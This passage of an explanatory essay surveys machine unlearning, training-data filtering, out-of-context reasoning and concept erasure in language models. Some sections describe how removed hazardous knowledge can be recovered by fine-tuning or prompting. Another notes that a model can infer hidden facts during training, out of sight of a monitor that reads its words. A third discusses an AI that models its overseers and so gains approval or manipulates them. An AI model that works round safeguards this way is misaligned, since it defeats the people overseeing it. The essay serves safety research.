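Logicians also study forgetting, an operation that removes vocabulary. Becker, Kern-Isberner and colleagues (2021), in *Forgetting Formulas and Signature Elements in Epistemic States*, explain a general definition by the computer scientist James Delgrande. Under this definition, one derives everything that follows from the known facts, then discards every statement that uses the forgotten word.

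Suppose someone believes four things: penguins are birds, nothing that flies is a penguin, anything that flies is a bird, and any bird that doesn't fly is a penguin. After forgetting "penguin", this person still believes that anything that flies is a bird, but has no other substantive beliefs about these animals.

Unlike contraction, forgetting gives a single answer, but it may be the wrong one for a developer. Forgetting the name "Xavier Ross" would leave the conclusion about Camila's child in place, because the conclusion is derived before the name is forgotten and doesn't mention Xavier. Forgetting "Wyatt Ross" would remove it, along with everything else about Wyatt. Becker and colleagues tried to apply Delgrande's principles to individual statements instead of words and got only trivial operations, which they take as support for the view that forgetting vocabulary is essentially different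 from giving up a belief. A developer who wants to remove one fact from a model and keep the others about the same subject needs contraction, and so has to choose which supporting facts to remove with it.

### When clues add up

Most real evidence is weaker than the evidence about Camila's family. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu et al., 2025) describes a model that should forget that a certain person is a company's chief executive, but might still retain the facts that this person oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. None of these facts proves that the person is chief executive, but each makes it more likely.

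Suppose that ten people could be the chief executive and that the model has no other reason to favour any of them. The odds for this person start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Suppose also that each clue is four times as likely to be true of the chief executive as of anyone else, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 4. If the clues are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 4:

odds = 1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9

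probability = 64/(64 + 9) ≈ 88%

Deleting one of the three clues leaves the conclusion with odds of 16 to 9, or 64%, and deleting two leaves 4 to 9, or 31%. A developer would therefore have to remove two clues to make the conclusion less likely than not, and removing all three would only bring it back to 10%.

A developer can break a chain of deduction by removing one step, but a conclusion drawn from many clues doesn't depend on any single one. The problem gets worse when there are many weak clues. Ten independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise a probability of 10% to 99%, and deleting half of them would still leave it at 78%.

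Real clues overlap. Someone who signs executive decisions probably attends board meetings too, so the two clues together are weaker evidence than the multiplication suggests. But deleting one of them also achieves less, because the other still carries most of the same information.

### What happened when researchers tested deep unlearning

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts such as birthplaces and jobs, and collected 48 rules for deriving some relationships from others. They trained four models on the facts, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time, with four unlearning methods.

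Two of the methods are gradient ascent and NPO. The other two start by overtraining a copy of the model on the target fact. The task-vector method then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model, while a method called Who's Harry Potter lowers the probability of the words that overtraining made more likely.

Wu and colleagues use two measures. One, which they call recall, has nothing to do with a model recalling a fact. It is the share of a minimal set of deletions that the method carried out:

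recall = |removed facts ∩ minimal set| / |minimal set|

They use whichever minimal set gives the highest share. The other measure, accuracy, is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows. A method that removed exactly one minimal set would score 1 on both.

No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any of the models. Gradient ascent came closest, with an accuracy of 0.77 on its best model when recall was at least 0.8. Removing one family relationship therefore also removed 23% of the facts the model should have kept. Who's Harry Potter reached at most 0.21 on the same test. Most of the damage was to facts close to the target. On the two larger models, gradient ascent's accuracy was about 0.6 for family relationships but above 0.8 for biographical facts. Gradient ascent did little damage when it only had to remove the target fact.

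A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient threshold, because if a method removes eight facts from a minimal set of ten and nothing else, the target still follows, by the definition of minimal. However, the methods received only the target, not a list of its supporting facts. The experiment therefore tested whether removing the target would also remove its supporting facts, and it is not very surprising that it didn't.

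Wei and colleagues replaced the fixed rules with a judge, a powerful language model whose verdicts they checked against those of human experts. They use Wikidata, a large public database, to suggest facts that might connect the two entities in the target fact. The unlearned model answers yes, no or unknown to each candidate, and they keep the facts that it affirms with enough confidence. The judge then estimates how strongly these facts support the target. The target counts as unlearned if this score is below a chosen limit.

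They found that testing only the target fact overestimates how well unlearning works, and that even related facts the model held with low confidence could considerably undermine it. One of their examples is a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but knows that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. A judge would readily accept the inference that Mount Fuji is a volcano, although it isn't certain, because some craters come from meteorites.

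A score of this kind depends on the judge as well as the model. If a better reasoner replaces the judge, a fact that counted as unlearned may no longer count as unlearned, even though the model has not changed.

Whether a removed fact still affects a model's answers also depends on the type of inference a question requires. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six methods on questions that depend on a removed fact without mentioning it. For example, a model that has forgotten that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France might be asked on which continent he held citizenship. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the task-vector method reduced accuracy by 63.5% on such chained questions, but by only 27.6% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a consequence that turned out false. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy by 88.6% on those backward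 questions, but by only 33.3% on questions that require ruling out alternatives. A developer who tests one form of inference therefore learns rather little about the others.

### Spreading the deletion to related examples

One response is to widen the forget set. In *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) start with the training examples that someone has asked a company to delete and look for others that could reveal the same information. For example, the request might cover a sentence about Acme's plan to buy BetaAI for $850 million, while another sentence in the training data describes Acme's largest investment of the year as worth about $850 million.

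The GraphSU method links training examples that resemble each other in meaning, share names, relationships or values, or would push the model's internal states in similar directions during training. It then spreads a score along these links from the examples requested for removal. An example scores highly if many short, strong links lead to it. The requested examples get the full forgetting loss, and their highest-scoring neighbours get at most about a third of it.

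Khan and colleagues compared this with applying the same loss to the requested examples alone. They measured leakage, the share of test prompts that drew out something very close to the deleted answer. When removing whole answers from GPT-2 Medium, a very small model from 2019, leakage fell from 56.3% to 6.8% on a benchmark of interconnected facts and from 93.3% to 46.8% on a benchmark of invented authors. With a newer model of 3 billion parameters, leakage on the invented authors fell from 93.7% to 13.3%.

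The method worked much less well when it had to remove only part of an answer. In that case, leakage on the authors fell from 100% to 81.7% for GPT-2 Medium and from 94.3% to 87% for the newer model. The test prompts include direct questions, paraphrases and indirect questions, so a fall in leakage partly reflects better suppression of plain recall. Because these models are weak, testing them reveals little about what a capable reasoner could reconstruct.

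### Cutting the cheapest set of facts

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind R²MU, tested larger and more recent models in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. Their method, DUMIC, searches the model itself for the facts that support a target, then removes as few of them as it can.

Suppose the target fact is that Ron Weasley, in the Harry Potter novels, is Ginny Weasley's brother. DUMIC starts at Ron and prompts the model for facts about him, which yields names such as Arthur, his father. It also looks for names missing from the model's answers, using the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into likely words. For each name, it prompts the model for how that person is related to Ron. It then repeats the process from Arthur and the others until it reaches Ginny or hits a step limit. The search took 80 seconds per target on one model and 158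 on the other.

Many of the resulting paths prove nothing, since two people can share an acquaintance without being siblings. Another language model therefore checks each path and discards those whose facts don't support the target. DUMIC also drops facts that the original model hadn't really learned.

The next step is to solve a standard network problem called minimum cut, which means finding the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal leaves no path from one end to the other. Each fact is a link, and DUMIC uses the model's confidence in the fact as its weight. Suppose the model is 90% confident that Arthur is Ron's father, 80% confident that he is Ginny's, 95% confident that Molly is Ron's mother and 60% confident that she is Ginny's. Two paths connect Ron to Ginny, one through each parent. The minimum cut removes Ginny's link to each parent, with a total weight of 0.8 +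 0.6 = 1.4, compared with 1.85 for Ron's links. If several paths share a fact, removing that fact breaks them all.

This is kernel contraction with a rule that removes whatever the model is least sure of. The rule is convenient but crude, because it could remove a rare but vital fact about a drug interaction and keep a piece of celebrity trivia in which the model has more confidence.

DUMIC also evaluates each path separately. It would handle the evidence about Camila's child well, but it might leave all three clues about the chief executive in place, since none is convincing alone. The model would then still assign the conclusion a probability of 88%.

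### The cost of removing all the support

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, two open models with about 30 billion parameters each. They extracted 4,122 relationships from the seven Harry Potter novels. For each model, they chose as targets the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths. They then compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets plus every supporting fact the search had found, and the targets plus only the facts in the minimum cut.

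Their main score measures how much of the support is gone. A path scores 1 if the model now gets any fact on it wrong in a multiple-choice test. Otherwise, its score is the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the path's weakest fact. The researchers average these scores over the paths for each target and then over the targets. They also check whether the model still gives the same answers about nearby facts that don't support the target, and how well it does on a general reasoning test.

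They ran five unlearning methods. The table gives the results for NPO with a retaining loss. Before unlearning, the reasoning scores were 0.90 for Qwen and 0.81 for Gemma.

| Model | Forget set | Support removed | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 targets | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all support found (616 facts) | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
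| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cut (236 facts) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Gemma4-31B | 100 targets | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all support found (639 facts) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and minimum cut (232 facts) | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Removing all the support worked, but Gemma kept only 20% of its answers about nearby facts with this method. With gradient ascent or plain NPO, it kept none of them and its reasoning score fell to zero, so the perfect removal scores for those methods come from a model that no longer works. With the minimum cut, gradient ascent left Gemma with scores of 0.91 for nearby answers and 0.70 for reasoning, but removed only 69% of the support.

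On Qwen, the cut achieved most of the removal with much less damage to nearby facts. On Gemma, it left much of the support in place, perhaps because DUMIC's search had missed it. A separate search of the relationships extracted from the novels found 2,794 valid paths in Gemma's knowledge, but DUMIC's search found only 1,376. Without the Jacobian lens, it would have found 828.

Some of the improvement also came from training on more examples. When Wang and colleagues enlarged Qwen's targets-only forget set to 236 examples, the same size as the set with the cut, the score for NPO with a retaining loss rose from 0.56 to 0.72. The set with the cut scored 0.88, so about half of the gain came from the choice of supporting facts. With all five methods, the cut scored higher than the enlarged set but did more damage to nearby facts.

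The results got worse as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score across the five methods was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The weakest method's score fell from nearly 1 to 0.49. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search found less of the support for the added targets, though these had fewer known supporting paths than the original 50 and one might have expected them to be easier. A developer who wanted to remove a dangerous subject would probably have to target many more than 200 facts.

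A model can still re-derive a conclusion even when the average is high, because each target had roughly 30 known supporting paths and one intact path is enough. A wrong answer on a multiple-choice test is also weak evidence that a supporting fact has been removed, since Deeb and Roger's retraining test recovered most of the facts a model had apparently unlearned.

### What a model actually works out

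A defender of partial removal can reply that no real model draws every conclusion its facts support. Deductive closure describes a perfect reasoner, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an unrealistic idealization. The philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted a closed belief set as what someone is committed to believing, which is usually more than they believe. A model might likewise have the facts about Camila's marriage and Wyatt's paternity and never combine them.

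The reply is a partly valid objection to the experiments. Wei and colleagues' judge does the reasoning for the model, and Wang and colleagues' score measures whether the supporting facts survive, not whether the model uses them. Maccoby and Wang set a goal closer to behaviour, that a reasoning model should neither reveal the forgotten information nor indirectly reconstruct it in its chain of thought. A model could meet that goal for a while even with many of the supporting facts still in its weights.

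Partial removal may therefore still be useful. Suppose there are ten separate routes to a conclusion, and the model has a 10% chance of finding each one whenever it answers a question. It will reach the conclusion in 65% of its answers, or 19% if a developer removes eight of the routes. If the remaining two are long, the model will also take longer to reach it.

But a user who asks the same question ten times would still have an 88% chance of getting the conclusion at least once, if each attempt is independent. With a stronger model, the user would need fewer attempts. If the model found each of the two remaining routes half the time, it would reach the conclusion in 75% of its answers, more often than the weaker model did before any deletions.

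## Can a model work out what its training data left out?

Unlearning tries to remove unwanted material that a model has already learned. A developer can instead filter that material out of the data before training. The resulting model is the ideal that unlearning methods try to match. Any correct answers it gives about the missing subject come from inference, luck or text that the filter missed.

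### Leaving a subject out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The filter first checked each document against a list of specialist terms. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data. A small classifier assessed the rest and discarded those that looked dangerous. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged, about 8% of the main dataset.

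The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the biology removed from their training data, and about as well on tests of other subjects. They did no better than chance on a version of the WMDP questions that had them rate each possible answer separately, so they couldn't compare the options and pick the one that looked most likely.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them (training a finished model further). Their scores stayed comparatively low through 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning are usually enough to defeat safeguards that developers add after training. Unlike the unlearned models that Deeb and Roger retrained, a filtered model has no hidden facts to bring back, so an attacker has to supply all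 the material.

That is a real advantage, though O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not a lot for anyone who can already run a hundred. They expect good training text to be the bottleneck, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, while harming other abilities less. It also worked better on larger models, though one might have expected them to make more of whatever the filter missed. The largest filtered models needed about 7,000 times as much computing as unfiltered ones to do equally well on medical text.

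Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other teams' attempts to filter out toxic text, which sometimes left models easier to talk into bad behaviour. They speculate that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, whereas a model needs no particular knowledge to be rude or compliant. Some harmful knowledge is also hard to separate from useful knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of knowing how to hack, which overlaps heavily with knowing how to defend computers against hackers.

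### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A user can put the missing knowledge back. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a developer who wants to remove all knowledge of tigers from a model. In the paper's toy world, a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. After the removal, the model still has the concept of a cat, and it needs "big" and "striped" for zebras. A user can therefore define a tiger in one sentence and then ask about tigers. Removing "striped" as well would make the model worse at questions about zebras.

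Their more serious example is a model whose training data never included the word "bomb". If the model has learned enough chemistry and can reason, a user could describe a substance with the right properties and have the model derive a recipe. No unlearning method can prevent this, because even a model that never trained on the material could derive the recipe the same way. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter prompts and answers, which is action-level control. They add that refusals can leak information, since a malicious user may learn from them which recipes are worth pursuing.

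*UnUnlearning* contains no experiment, but O'Brien and colleagues ran a relevant one the following year. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract, which isn't surprising because the researchers had chosen questions that a non-expert could easily answer with it at hand. They didn't test the harder case, in which the user gives only a description and the model has to work out the recipe. They also point out that someone who can search for the right paper doesn't gain much from having a model read it to them.

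Circuit breaking, another defence they tried, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, as RMU does. It did stop models from answering, even when they were given the abstract. But no defence, alone or combined with filtering, worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from this weakness. It could train one filtered model, connect the model to a database of sensitive biology for vetted researchers, and withhold the database from everyone else.

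### Clues scattered across the training data

A model might also work out the missing information without help from the user. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts spread across its training data, without those facts in the prompt.

In their best-known experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance between "City 50337" and some known city, for example 16,900 km to Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but the training data never included this fact. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised. Then they asked the model which city it was, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. Across Paris and four other hidden cities,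 it gave the right name 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred to choose a typical local food, giving the right answer an average probability of 57% when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

There were five tasks in all:

| Task | Training data | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances from a hidden city to known ones | Which city it is | Right name 56% of the time |
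| Coins | Individual coin flips | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, though its probabilities distinguished a 70% coin from an 80% coin in 22 of 24 cases |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 hidden functions | Each function's formula | Defined most of the simple ones, struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two unnamed functions | Which two functions they are | Poor, but better than the baseline |
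| Parity | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones are odd or even | The value of each hidden number | 80% probability on the right values |

GPT-3.5 did worse than it had after training when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt and didn't let it write out its reasoning. It essentially failed the tasks about cities, coins and parity. It therefore probably worked out the hidden facts during training, when a monitor that reads its words could not have noticed.

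These results are from 2024, when Treutlein and colleagues thought models were unlikely to be able to do this in dangerous settings. The training data in their experiments was almost entirely about the hidden facts, whereas clues to a real hazard would be scattered among a huge number of unrelated documents. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and the best models are now far ahead of both.

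In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a later model, GPT-4o, on abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to its most likely explanation. They trained it on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots talking. The researchers then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German, and asked for its name. To answer "Pangolin", it had to recognise the behaviour, match it to a description from training and recall the chatbot's name, all without writing out its reasoning.

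GPT-4o said "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had seen no examples. It failed on the other two chatbots, and examples of Axolotl's speech made it less likely to give that name. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed on all three. This is evidence of the ability in only one of the six pairings of model and chatbot.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in rounds on text with more and more words that begin with vowels. A copy already trained on the description of Axolotl reached 50% after four rounds, while a copy without that training needed seven. A description in the training data can therefore make a behaviour easier to train into a model later, even if that data contains no examples of it.

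Imran and colleagues also summarise earlier research showing that accuracy at deduction from training data rises steadily with model size, but that models struggle to chain several facts together silently. A model that reasons in writing can get round this by recalling one fact, writing it down and using it to find the next. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, it is still an open question whether harmless data that has passed a filter can give rise to dangerous capabilities in practice.

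### Deleting a discovery and asking for it back

In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposes testing whether AI can make scientific discoveries by having a model re-derive a result that has been removed from it. The tester picks a known result, such as a theorem, and removes it along with its "forget-closure", which includes paraphrases, the lemmas that lead to the theorem, and longer chains of reasoning that would reconstruct it. The model then has to derive the theorem again from basic axioms, using the tools it is given, and software checks the proof.

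Nobody could pass this test as literally stated, because removing everything that entails the theorem would also remove the axioms. The tester therefore has to decide which steps to delete and which to leave as starting points. Leaving too much may let the model pass just by filling in an obvious last step, while deleting too much means that a failure is only weak evidence about the model. Deep unlearning has the opposite aim, so a safety team would count it as a failure if Yang's model scientist passed.

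Yang's paper proposes an experiment but doesn't run it. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a weaker version in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They made three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters unlearn 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They did this by rewarding each model for readable answers that revealed nothing about the target algorithm. This suppressed direct recall but preserved the models' knowledge of the surrounding computer science.

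They then gave the models programming problems whose solutions run fast enough only if they use the missing algorithm. A model could test its code, and when a solution failed, a second copy of the model commented on what had gone wrong. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm.

Without hints, the models failed to recover 9 of the 20 algorithms, including Strassen's method for multiplying matrices and the Knuth–Morris–Pratt method for searching text, which Yang had suggested as a test case. Between them, the models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms rated easiest on a programming website, but none of the six hardest. The largest model found Dijkstra's algorithm in 88% of its attempts. With a brief hint about the general approach, two of the models recovered Knuth–Morris–Pratt, in 16% and 3% of attempts.

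Zhao and colleagues treat these success rates as an approximate upper limit on the models' ability to invent algorithms, because any leftover memory would help. This is only partly convincing, because their training rewarded models for keeping away from the algorithm, so a model may have failed by avoiding the right idea rather than being unable to think of it. To reduce this risk, they kept the programming problems out of the unlearning data. Step-by-step hints also raised one model's average success rate from 30% to 73%, but such hints reveal the idea, so the improvement shows mainly that the model can still write the code.

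They also tried leaving the weights alone and only preventing the models from writing the algorithm's name. This cut success rates by 19–39%, which suggests that the models relied on the name to retrieve what they had memorised.

### Models that stop at a date

Training on old text avoids the problem of leftover memory, at least in principle. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a current model to pretend it is 1930 doesn't reliably remove what it knows about later events. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, instead trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931.

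Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training text for anachronisms, but some later knowledge still got in. An earlier, smaller version learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws of his New Deal, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from documents with the wrong date, modern introductions or footnotes in old books, and modern software for reading scanned pages, which can insert invented present-day facts into the transcription. A developer who filters out a dangerous subject faces the same difficulty, but the leaks are harder to notice than anachronisms.

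In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more precautions with TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details. To teach it to answer questions, they used only responses built from the words of a document written before the cut-off. They then measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of historical events. TypewriterLM and other historical models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cut-offs than to those of earlier events, while a modern model showed little difference. Luo and colleagues still consider it hard to eliminate leaks completely.

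Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on everything up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions one recent attempt at this kind of test, Machina Mirabilis, and also suggests placing models in artificial worlds with hidden laws to see whether they discover those laws. An advantage of artificial worlds is that no old book can reveal their laws.

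Historical models are so far too weak for a failure to mean much. In Luo and colleagues' tests on a set of hard school science questions, GPT-1900, which has 3.3 billion parameters, scored 24% and talkie scored 36%, while guessing gives about 25%. GPT-1900's standard base model also includes some data from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the description of one GPT-1900 version.

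talkie has managed a more modest kind of inference. Although digital computers postdate nearly everything it read, it can write very short Python programs if the prompt includes examples. In one case the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs are either one line long or small changes to an example, but Levine and colleagues found that historical models improve at this, slowly, as they get larger.

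### Proofs that were in no training data

The strongest evidence that models can go beyond their training data comes from mathematics in 2026. In October, OpenAI released one of its models' proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems computers can't efficiently do even slightly better than the standard approximations. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the construction in the proof completely new. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory.

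These proofs were absent from the training data because nobody had written them. A developer who leaves a provable result out of the data therefore can't assume that a model will be unable to derive it.

The model did have decades of related mathematics to build on. If a developer removed that from the training data too, the proof would presumably be much harder to find, and many provable results may be beyond any current model. But the same filtering would delay a stronger model less.

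Most dangerous knowledge can't be proved from axioms in this way. To learn which of two plausible laboratory procedures keeps a virus alive, someone has to try them or find evidence that favours one over the other.

### How much follows from a little evidence

In *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a good enough reasoner would need far less evidence than people expect. He imagines a world full of Einsteins that receives a slow, sparse signal from the sky. By thinking hard about each new piece of the signal, the people in this world learn a great deal about the senders, who turn out to be running the receivers' world as a simulation.

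The argument behind the story is stronger than the story itself. In the ideal case, each bit of evidence halves the number of remaining theories, so 20 bits are enough to pick out one theory among a million. A single frame of video contains millions of bits. Human scientists use only a small part of the information in front of them, so the amount of data people needed for a discovery is a poor guide to how much an ideal reasoner would need. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple might think of general relativity by the third frame. He doesn't claim that it would be sure of the theory, or even consider it the most likely one.

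The pseudonymous blogger titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that so little data fits a great many theories. The clues about the chief executive shifted the odds because their likelihood ratio was well above 1, but the video frames are almost as likely under Newton's theory as under relativity.

Near the Earth's surface, the two theories differ by roughly one part in a billion. For an apple that falls one metre, that is about a billionth of a metre, while one pixel of the video might cover a millimetre. The likelihood ratio is therefore almost exactly 1, and the simpler theory remains more probable. The video's millions of bits describe the colour of the apple and the shape of the leaves, which are equally compatible with both theories.

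Both are right about different things. Yudkowsky is right that it's possible to come up with a theory worth considering by thinking about very little data. When Einstein completed general relativity, almost the only observation that contradicted Newton's theory was a tiny discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. But it took further measurements, such as the bending of starlight during the eclipse of 1919, to persuade most physicists. Merely coming up with an idea can be enough to do harm if the user or the model can easily test it.

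The hidden-city experiment shows roughly how far models have been from ideal reasoning. Three accurate distances are normally enough to locate a point on the globe. GPT-3.5 had about 5,000 noisy distances per city and still named the wrong city, or none, 44% of the time. A better reasoner could avoid most of those failures with the same data.

A filtered model also learns from far more than three frames of video, since filtering typically leaves more than 90% of the training text. Whether the model can infer a missing fact depends on whether anything in that text would be different if the fact were different. Almost nothing would change with a random password, but a scientific law may leave traces in thousands of documents that no filter would flag.

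### Keeping an AI ignorant of people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant suggest a much broader kind of ignorance. They argue that researchers should put more effort into AI systems that don't model humans at all. One reason is that if an AI can predict what its overseers will approve of, it can produce work that looks good to them, so their approval becomes weaker evidence that the work is good. An AI that knows nothing about people would also find it harder to manipulate them.

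The proposal plainly wouldn't work for a language model trained on human writing. It makes more sense for a system that designs materials or bridges and learns only from physics and simulations. Even this system would have some clues about people, since its numbers might be in base ten and its bridges would all have to carry loads of a certain size. Yudkowsky thinks a strong reasoner would soon infer that someone had set these tasks, and perhaps roughly how big that someone was.

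titotal's objection applies here with more force than it does to physics. Countless kinds of creature might count in tens and want bridges. The clues say almost nothing about which arguments people find persuasive or when they stop checking, and those are the things a manipulator needs to know. Human psychology is full of accidents of evolution that nobody could derive from a list of engineering problems. So the system might well conclude that it has makers while remaining unable to deceive them in any sophisticated way.

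This ignorance would be hard to preserve once people started using the system. Each time engineers rejected one design and accepted another, they would reveal something about what they notice and what they miss. If developers trained the system on thousands of these decisions, it could learn to exploit the engineers' blind spots even if it had never read anything about people. Developers could avoid some of this by using physical tests to judge the designs, but that would limit the system to problems where such tests exist. The system also couldn't write a letter, teach a class or follow instructions in ordinary language, which is most of what people now use AI for.

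## What does erasing a concept from a model's activations achieve?

Concept erasure edits a model's activations so that later layers can't use a chosen concept, such as a job applicant's gender. Unlike unlearning and data filtering, it leaves the model's knowledge in place.

Most erasure methods rely on the observation that a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's activations. A list of a thousand activations is a point in a space with a thousand dimensions, just as two numbers can mark a point on a map. Suppose a model had only two activations, which average (5, 2) for texts about women and (1, 2) for texts about men. The difference between the averages, (4, 0), is the direction for gender, and the further a text's activations lie along it, the more likely the text is to be about a woman. In a real model, the direction usually combines thousands of activations,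 so no single activation represents gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes taking this difference of averages as the standard way to find a concept's direction.

A linear probe is the simplest tool for reading such a direction. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a prediction.

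### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection. It begins by training a linear probe to detect the concept. If u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the method replaces each list of activations x with

x − (x · u)u

where x · u measures how far x extends along u. The probe now computes the same total for every input, which makes it useless. A new probe can often still find the concept in some other direction, so the method trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats until new probes do no better than always guessing the most common answer.

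Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on word vectors, lists of numbers that represent single words. A linear probe's accuracy at distinguishing words with male associations from words with female ones fell from 100% to 54.4% after ten rounds and to 49.3% after 35. Removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", reduced it only to 80.7%, so the vectors evidently encode gender in more ways than people think to look for.

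Each round also deletes any other information encoded in that direction. When the researchers trained 300 probes to remove gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an early language model, a classifier's accuracy at identifying each person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) later showed that a single projection, which removes the direction between the class averages, protects word vectors from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds do and disturbs the relations between words less.

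### Linear guardedness

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) say that activations linearly guard a concept if no linear probe can predict it with a lower average loss than a probe that ignores the activations and always gives the same answer. This must hold for every convex (bowl-shaped) loss, including those normally used to train probes. They prove that it holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept.

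One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear probe's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average activation. If the loss is convex, varying the outputs around that average can't reduce the group's loss. So if all groups have the same average activation, the probe does no better than one that gives every input the same output.

LEACE, the method, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

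r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of the activations. The method subtracts μ from x, then applies W, which rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes that part and leaves the rest unchanged.

For a concept with two values, LEACE removes only one dimension. To erase part of speech (18 categories, such as noun and verb) from BERT's activations, it removed 17 dimensions. Iterative nullspace projection removed 360 without fully erasing it.

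### A label that linear probes miss

A concept can be hidden from linear probes but still present in the activations if the activations have the same average for each value of the concept. For example, suppose the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are each labeled with the product of their coordinates. The first and last points get the label 1, and the middle two get −1. Both pairs average (0, 0), so the label is already guarded and LEACE would leave the points unchanged, even though multiplying the coordinates still gives the label.

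A linear probe gives the point (x, y) the score ax + by + c. Its average score for each pair is:

label 1: ((a + b + c) + (−a − b + c)) / 2 = c

label −1: ((a − b + c) + (−a + b + c)) / 2 = c

The two averages are equal for any a and b, so ordinary training ends with a = b = 0, and the probe outputs 50% for every point. A nonlinear probe that multiplies the coordinates classifies every point correctly.

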